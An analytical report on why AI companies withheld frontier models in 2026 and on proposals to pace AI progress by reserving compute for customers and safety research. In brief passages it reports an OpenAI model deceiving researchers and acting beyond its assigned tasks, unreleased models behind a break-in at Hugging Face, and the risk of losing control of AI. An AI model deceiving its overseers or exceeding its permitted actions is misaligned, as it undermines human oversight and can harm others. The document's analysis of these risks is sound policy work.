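A rival that can buy the leader's best model can use it for its own AI research. Suppose access would make a rival's researchers 20% more productive than they are with their own models. Under Greenblatt's formula, the rival's software would then improve about 10% faster, gaining it about five weeks over a one-year explosion. In Gan's model of three level labs, a five-week head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to between 35% and 36%. With a prize of $1 trillion, that increase is worth about $22 billion, or roughly a third of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a leader in a short explosion could give up a lot of sales to protect a small lead.

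In a ten-year takeoff, rivals would match the leader's strongest model within months. The leader would have to withhold one model after another, losing sales each time, and would stay only slightly ahead.

Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, training their own model to imitate its outputs. Distillation takes time, so in a one-year explosion the leader might already have a better model by the time the copy was ready. The copy could still help a rival that was far behind. Over ten years, competitors could copy every generation, which would push down the price of access to the best models. A developer can make copying harder without withholding a model entirely, for instance by selling a finished product that shows customers only the results.

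Selling products instead of access could also be more profitable. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this depends on the developer's lead. With a long lead, it can sell access at a high markup. If several developers have equally strong models, access becomes cheap, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products or owns the compute to run them. A developer with a narrow lead, like OpenAI or Anthropic, may do best by using its strongest model to build products that competitors can't match with older models.

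Financial trading is an even better reason to keep a model private, because a trading idea loses value when others have it too. Suppose a model finds a price difference between two markets that would earn one firm $100 million a year. If five firms buy access and find the same difference, they bid against each other and together earn less than one firm would alone. The developer can charge them only part of that smaller sum. By contrast, a model that checks invoices is useful to every buyer, even if the others have it too.

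Drug discovery also rewards the company that gets a result first, because it can patent the new drug. But clinical trials take years, so in a one-year explosion the drug would earn nothing in time to pay for compute. Trading profits could arrive within days and pay for rented chips. Over ten years both drugs and trading could pay for compute, though the developer would have to compete with companies that know these industries far better.

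The best-known uses of unreleased models in 2026 were scientific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. These results brought the companies prestige but are not evidence that using a model privately earns more than selling it.

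Safety can also be a reason to withhold a model, depending on the danger. If customers might use it for cyberattacks, withholding it helps until a rival releases something similar. If the model deceives people or ignores its instructions, it can still do damage inside the company, where it may work on the systems that will build its successor. Unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

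Faster progress makes the safety problem harder. Anthropic took about three months to develop safeguards it considered good enough for general release of its strongest model. With the same delay and a new model every month, customers would be about three models behind, even if the company wanted to sell each one as soon as it was safe. In a ten-year takeoff, a three-month delay would matter much less and give defenders time to repair vulnerable software.

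### Reasons to sell

A company loses less revenue by withholding a model when customers are happy with its older ones. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, although most customers couldn't use its strongest model for much of that time. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the quality of its models in practice, as customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A developer can apparently sell its second-best model well until a competitor offers something better.

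The revenue a developer lost by withholding its strongest model would matter little in a one-year explosion, but in a ten-year takeoff rivals would reinvest their revenue several times while the developer went without that money.

Investors usually expect a company to sell its best product. Big Technology warns that keeping the newest models private would probably destroy developers' revenue from selling direct access to them. But withholding one model didn't put investors off Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision unusual for a company worth around $380 billion that was reportedly preparing to go public, but thought it could pay off in the long run. By May, Anthropic's valuation had risen about two and a half times. Investors could see that its revenue was growing quickly, though, and they might be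 less patient with a company that withheld a model while its sales were falling.

Anthropic also has some legal room to give up profit. It explains in its share-sale filing that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This permits it to withhold a model for safety reasons but doesn't oblige it to do so whenever its staff are worried.

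Investors' expectations matter less in a short explosion. If it lasted a year, a listed company would publish only about four quarterly reports during it, and a fall in the share price would mostly affect the company's ability to pay for chips that arrived afterwards. Over ten years, the company would have to keep persuading lenders and shareholders to finance the next data centre.

Keeping the strongest model off the market could help or hurt recruitment. A researcher who wants to use the best model has a reason to join the only company where that is possible. But staff whose pay includes shares will care about lost sales, and some may object to secrecy. In a one-year explosion, new employees would have little time to become useful, so keeping existing staff would matter more than hiring. Over ten years, a company known for good products would probably find hiring easier.

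Customer feedback matters least for AI research, so losing it would hurt a developer more in a slow takeoff than in a fast explosion. In either case, the developer can get some feedback by selling to selected customers. *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces an expansion of Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

Competition limits how long a company can withhold a model without losing customers. Once a rival sells something equally good, the leader gains little commercially by keeping its own version private, unless it has already built a better one. Big Technology expects five to seven developers at the top, which makes a long delay expensive in a ten-year takeoff. In a one-year explosion, the leader might finish each new model before its closest rival matched the previous one, so it could keep its newest model private throughout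 while selling older ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman rejected hoarding the best AI. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he told an interviewer, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". OpenAI still earns much of its money by selling its best models, but a promise to sell them will be much harder to keep if holding one back could determine which company wins.

### What the companies did in 2026

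| Model | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic gave access only to selected partners | Safety, because of possible cyberattacks |
| Anthropic's two most advanced models, June | Anthropic suspended access | Government order |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI initially limited the release | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI slowed the release | Safety, because of possible cyberattacks |
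| Anthropic's Model 2, August | Anthropic used it internally and planned no release | An exploratory model not intended for release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI cancelled the release | Safety, because of its behaviour in tests |

Neither company cited a compute shortage or the hope of greater profit as its reason. Either could still have been a factor, since a company would rather tell the public that its model is too dangerous than that it has too few chips.

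### Claude Mythos and the shortage of chips

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it offered access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff used Mythos heavily for coding and generating data, according to a separate risk assessment by the company.

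Anthropic chose this restriction, though its safety policy didn't require it, and could choose differently for another model. In the announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it planned to keep Mythos Preview off general sale but eventually wanted customers to have similarly capable models, once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by late May, Anthropic claimed "swift progress" on safeguards and planned to release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks. Its staff had started using Mythos three months earlier. The next model came in two versions. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and offered Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted.

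Some people suspected that Anthropic was simply short of chips. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that these suspicions grew as the company's services became less reliable and outside analysts questioned how large an advance Mythos was. Anthropic has said that its motive was purely safety. According to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore, OpenAI repeated an analyst's suggestion about limited compute in a memo to investors. OpenAI had a strong interest in this explanation because it was competing with Anthropic and used the same memo to advertise its own larger supply of compute.

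Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* also asks whether calling a model "most dangerous" had become another way to advertise it as the most powerful. It notes that OpenAI, too, was planning to offer a cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners.

The timing fits both explanations. Anthropic announced the plan for a wider release three weeks after announcing its lease of SpaceX's chips. It may have finished the safeguards, found enough chips, or both.

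Later restrictions are much harder to explain by a shortage of chips. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the Mythos and Fable versions of that release are the same underlying model, so the same request should take about as much compute on either. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but still requires Mythos customers to pass its checks. A chip shortage would give it a reason to limit both, so the difference in access is good evidence that safety was a real concern.

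Dario Amodei counts the delay to Mythos among the safety measures that cost Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Amodei's examples were expensive for the company but thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases. Outsiders can't tell how much the delay cost without knowing how many customers would have bought Mythos and how many chips they would have needed.

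### Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company described it as one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to sell.

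Model 2 was better at Anthropic's own work than at most other things. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But its lead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic left out some general skills because it built the model for internal use.

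If so, Anthropic gave up relatively few sales by keeping Model 2 off the market. Models like this could become common in a research-led explosion, because a developer might not want to spend time making each new AI researcher useful to accountants and lawyers. Mowshowitz also suggests that Anthropic may have considered Model 2 too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would speed up other developers. Anthropic mentions neither reason in its explanation.

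OpenAI had planned to sell GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

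Safety is a believable explanation here. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, which customers would probably have paid for, and it gave up the release while competing hard with Anthropic. But the sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models a week before. It kept selling those and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

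### When the government decides

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the Commerce Department did this through export controls, and that the models returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. A June executive order had called for companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release, though this was supposed to be voluntary.

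The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, which is about 5% of a one-year explosion but only 0.5% of a ten-year takeoff. A 30-day review before release would likewise be a minor delay in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the company could have a better model by the time officials finished.

Such orders don't necessarily slow research. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes withdrawing finished models from pausing work on the next one. Customers may not see a difference, since a model can be unavailable in either case. But if the government stops only sales, the developer loses revenue and can still use its chips to train a successor. A government that wanted to slow an explosion would have to regulate what companies do with their models internally.

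### Employees debate internal-only models

By November, the debate had moved from delaying particular models to keeping all future frontier models inside the companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources were anonymous, it's hard to judge how many employees held each view.

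The proposal for internal-only models is mainly about safety, but it would also give each company private use of its best research tool. Employees concerned about safety and executives who want a research lead could therefore recommend the same policy. One version would let outsiders benefit through products for businesses, science or mathematics without giving them direct access to the model. Big Technology recommends a similar strategy for commercial reasons.

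Many employees had the opposite worry, that executives would choose profit over safety and release the models anyway. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that its responsibility begins during training and includes its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. However, Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

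### The prediction in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses its best models for AI research and sells others. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The company says it is keeping Agent-2 private because of the model's dangerous abilities, but its real aim is to concentrate on its own research. Only OpenBrain's leaders, a small team and a few dozen government officials are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do.

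In July, competitors release models that approach the coding ability OpenBrain had reached in January, and OpenBrain responds by selling Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of its best model at the time. By September it has the much stronger Agent-4, which it uses only internally. So the company can have a successful product on the market while its research accelerates out of customers' view.

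Real companies began withholding models earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario, and for a different reason. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its cyber abilities. At the time, the company still attributed the model's unusual gains to factors other than AI speeding up research. Model 2 is closer to the scenario's Agent-2, since it was especially good at research and had no planned release. But Anthropic disclosed Model 2's existence and test results in a public report, whereas the public in AI 2027 learns about Agent-4 from a leak.

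With Fable 5, Anthropic also sold customers the same model that its trusted partners used, with extra safeguards, instead of relying on a smaller one. OpenBrain's main American competitors are about six months behind it, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already helping to slow Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026. With a rival that close, a company that keeps a model private for six months risks losing many of its customers, which is worth doing only if it expects the explosion to be over before their money would have mattered.

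## Would reserving compute for customers slow an explosion?

A developer that expects a short explosion has good reason to move chips from customers to research. Several proposals from 2026 would limit this by reserving most of a developer's compute for customers and safety work. This would slow research, but by a much smaller proportion than the cut in research compute.

### The proposals

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for reserving compute for customers. The group, which also produced AI 2027, suggests that the US government require each leading company to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.

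The customer minimum lets companies keep earning revenue. They would have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outsiders, since either could turn customer compute back into research compute. They would also have to publish the code and results of the required safety research, with a few exceptions. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication would discourage companies from passing off one as the other, because a company would pay the full cost of the capability research and share the benefit with its competitors. The safety minimum could start at about 5% and rise once the rules worked.

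The AI Futures Project also describes a temporary pause in which all compute serves customers, a ban on using models less than nine months old for AI research, and a limit on the risk each company may create per month. It considers the risk limit the best of these in principle but the hardest to carry out. The project would impose strict limits around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

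In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global arrangement. None of these steps, as he summarises them, specifies how compute should be divided. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, prefers a conditional rule under which companies would move compute and staff out of risky automated research only after that research passed a set threshold.

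Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. But a requirement to reserve at least 70% of compute for customers would hardly favour Anthropic. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI probably spent about half of its budget on users in 2025.

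### Publishing how companies use compute

Any such rule depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly publish this information, using a four-step method.

1. The company logs every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and who ran it. For research jobs the log includes the code and datasets, and for inference it includes the model.
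2. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit. AI systems and people then decide which jobs could improve capabilities, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the likely error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as having no effect on capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

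A job that helps with both safety and capabilities counts as capability research. So do the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning and the work of coding agents that help train its successor.

In one example, a company without any limit uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training, so 66% helps improve models. A further 19% only serves customers. In the example with pacing, capability research gets 20% and customers get 51%.

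Companies could still misreport their compute, by mistake or deliberately. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal penalties, for instance by including them in companies' financial reports. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable with a 20% research share, but it would exceed the entire 5% share that the AI Futures Project would allow.

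### Why a large cut causes a modest delay

Gan's model gives an idea of how long these limits might delay an explosion. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The takeoff again lasts 18 months, and compute doubles every six months.

Research speed rises with the square root of research compute. A developer that loses half of its research chips can drop its least promising experiments and keep the best ones, so its speed falls to 1/√2, or 71%, instead of 50%. The slower developer also reaches each later stage when it has more chips, which shortens the delay further. If capability research gets a constant x percent of compute, the takeoff ends after this many months:

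T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x))

The table compares this with a case in which compute never grows but the takeoff still lasts 18 months at full speed.

| Research share | Speed at the start | End of takeoff if compute doubles every six months | End of takeoff if compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 25% | 71% | Month 22 | Month 25 |
| 10% | 45% | Month 28 | Month 40 |
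| 7.7% | 39% | Month 30 | Month 46 |
| 5% | 32% | Month 33 | Month 57 |

Cutting research by nine tenths therefore causes a delay of 15 months if compute is growing and more than three years if it isn't. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to improve capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. Its proposal would then resemble the 10% row, which has a delay of about ten months. That is slightly less than the year it thinks China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. Dean and Larsen's example, which reduces the research share from 66% to 20%, causes a delay of about seven months, again assuming that the explosion takes 18 months at full speed.

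The square-root assumption may understate how much a developer slows down when it has fewer chips. It is close to Ryan Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, but that covers only experiments. Once AI does most of the research, a developer that loses half its research chips also loses half its AI researchers. In the extreme case, research speed would be proportional to research compute. The 25% share would then cause a delay of 5.4 months instead of 4.1, and the 5% share a delay of 19 months instead of 15. The growth in chips would keep the delay fairly short even then.

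### How growing hardware erodes a delay

Suppose a developer has 100 chips and would use 50 of them for research. Its compute doubles every six months whether or not it delays the research. After a year it has 400 chips, and the same 50 are one eighth of the total. This is why, in Gan's companion paper on risk ceilings, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute. Without the delay, research would have taken half, so the developer can use the difference, 37.5% of its compute, for customers or safety.

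A developer that wants to catch up can use those chips for research instead, so a one-year pause at the start delays it by about five months. A one-year pause that starts in month 12 delays it by more than nine months, because less of the takeoff remains in which to catch up.

A fixed percentage limit weakens in a similar way. If research is limited to 5% of a compute stock that doubles every six months, after 20 months it gets as much compute as it would have had at full speed on the first day. To hold research compute constant, regulators would have to halve the research share every six months, from 5% to 1.25% within a year. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to adjust the minimums as they measure capabilities, but a limit of 1.25% would be extremely hard to audit.

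Most of the delay also comes too early. Gan's version of the compute minimums gives 7.7% to capability research and 25% to safety, which moves the end of the takeoff from month 18 to month 30. The first half of the gain in capability takes about 26 months instead of 15, but the second half takes 3.8 months instead of 2.9, so eleven of the twelve extra months come before the halfway point. The AI Futures Project raises this problem with its own proposal, because it thinks time is most valuable late in an explosion, when progress is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. Its nine-month rule would do better here, since a nine-month-old model is furthest behind when progress is fastest.

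Lifting a limit could also be dangerous. The AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement would leave "dry tinder", meaning large amounts of compute that companies could switch to capability research if the agreement collapsed. A developer that went from a 5% research share to 50% overnight would have ten times the research compute and, under the square-root rule, work about three times as fast.

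### Should customers or researchers give up the chips?

A regulator that wants more compute for safety can take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options by how much each reduces the chance of catastrophe (here, permanently losing control of AI) per unit of service that customers give up.

Both sources provide the same amount of compute for safety. Taking it from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new model, although people live longer with the existing models. In Gan's comparison, these side effects make compute from research 25% more effective at reducing danger. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when the takeoff ends.

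The answer depends on how many of those chips customers can use. If they can use all of them, their share of compute rises to 95% at the end of the takeoff. They then lose a lot from a delay, so taking the safety compute from them now sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. If they can't use any, their share stays at 45%, and taking it from capability research sacrifices less. The two options sacrifice the same amount when customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5%.

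Other assumptions can reverse the result. The elasticity in the table is that of research speed with respect to research compute.

| Assumption | Cheaper source of extra safety compute |
|---|---|
| Research share above 64%, or elasticity below 0.31 | Capability research, even if customers can use all the released chips |
| Baseline: research share 50%, elasticity 0.5 | Customers if they can use more than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff, otherwise capability research |
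| Research share below 42%, or elasticity above 0.85 | Customers, even if they can't use any of the released chips |

The amount of compute taken from customers also matters, because each chip they lose hurts them more than the last. Once they lose more than about 30% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, taking chips from capability research does less harm, even if customers can use everything that research releases.

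Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That is above the 64% threshold, so the safety compute should come from capability research. In 2025 the figure was at least 62%, just below the threshold. I think the conclusion for 2026 is plausible but uncertain. The 73% includes free users and office work, so the true research share could be below 64%. And if AI researchers running on the same chips raise the elasticity towards one, that strengthens the case for taking the safety compute from customers instead.

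Gan also calculates the chance of catastrophe under different rules, but these figures are scenario assumptions and their consequences, not estimates. The starting chance of 75% at full speed comes from the AI Futures Project, which chose it "for the sake of example". If customers give up 11.5% of their services during the takeoff, the developer can devote a constant 14.8% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, and the chance falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer concentrates the same sacrifice at the start, with more than a third of its compute going to safety at first, the chance falls to 51%. With a starting chance of 25%, this front-loaded plan lowers it to 14%.

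Front-loading helps because early discoveries make every later model safer, and because customers lose less early on, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer. All of this assumes that safety research works. If safety research produces nothing useful, the 7.7% limit on capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's companion paper, because the world spends longer with dangerous models.

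### Can customers' money undo the limit?

Revenue from the chips that a limit reserves for customers could, through the commercial loop, fund the research that the limit is meant to slow. Gan's model leaves this out, because compute in it grows at the same rate under any rule. The companion paper acknowledges that a developer could respond to a limit on its research share by investing enough to restore its speed.

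Gan's defence is that companies buy compute well before they use it, so a rule reserving it for customers can't change the stock of compute much during the takeoff and the year after it. This is mostly right for an 18-month takeoff, though a developer could still rent chips from someone else.

A minimum share also applies to any new chips a developer buys. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a developer that buys 100 more chips must use 70 for customers and 25 for safety, which leaves only five for capability research. If it had previously used 50% of its chips for capability research, it would need ten times as many chips in total to get back to the same amount of research compute.

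Extra sales probably wouldn't bring in nearly enough money for that. If every developer raised its customers' share of compute from 27% to 70%, about 2.6 times as much, they would have to cut prices to sell it all. If a 1% price cut increases use by 1.1%, close to the short-run estimate Gan cites, revenue would rise by only 9%. If it increases use by 2%, revenue would rise by 61%. A company acting alone would earn more by taking customers from its rivals, but a government rule would apply to its rivals too.

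The developer might even buy fewer chips, because new compute is worth less to a company that can use only a twentieth of it for capability research. Gan expects that a developer that can't find a use for its compute will eventually build less of it.

Revenue has more time to increase compute in a slow takeoff. If a takeoff would last ten years at full speed, with compute doubling every year, cutting the research share from 50% to 5% extends it to about 13 years. If extra sales let compute double every eight months instead, the takeoff would last 9.6 years, slightly less than with no limit. By then the developer would need about 28 times as many chips as yearly doubling would have given it, which is a lot to expect from sales alone. In the 18-month takeoff, the same proportional increase in the growth rate, from doubling every six months to every four, would still leave the developer eight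 months late, even if the extra chips started arriving on the first day.
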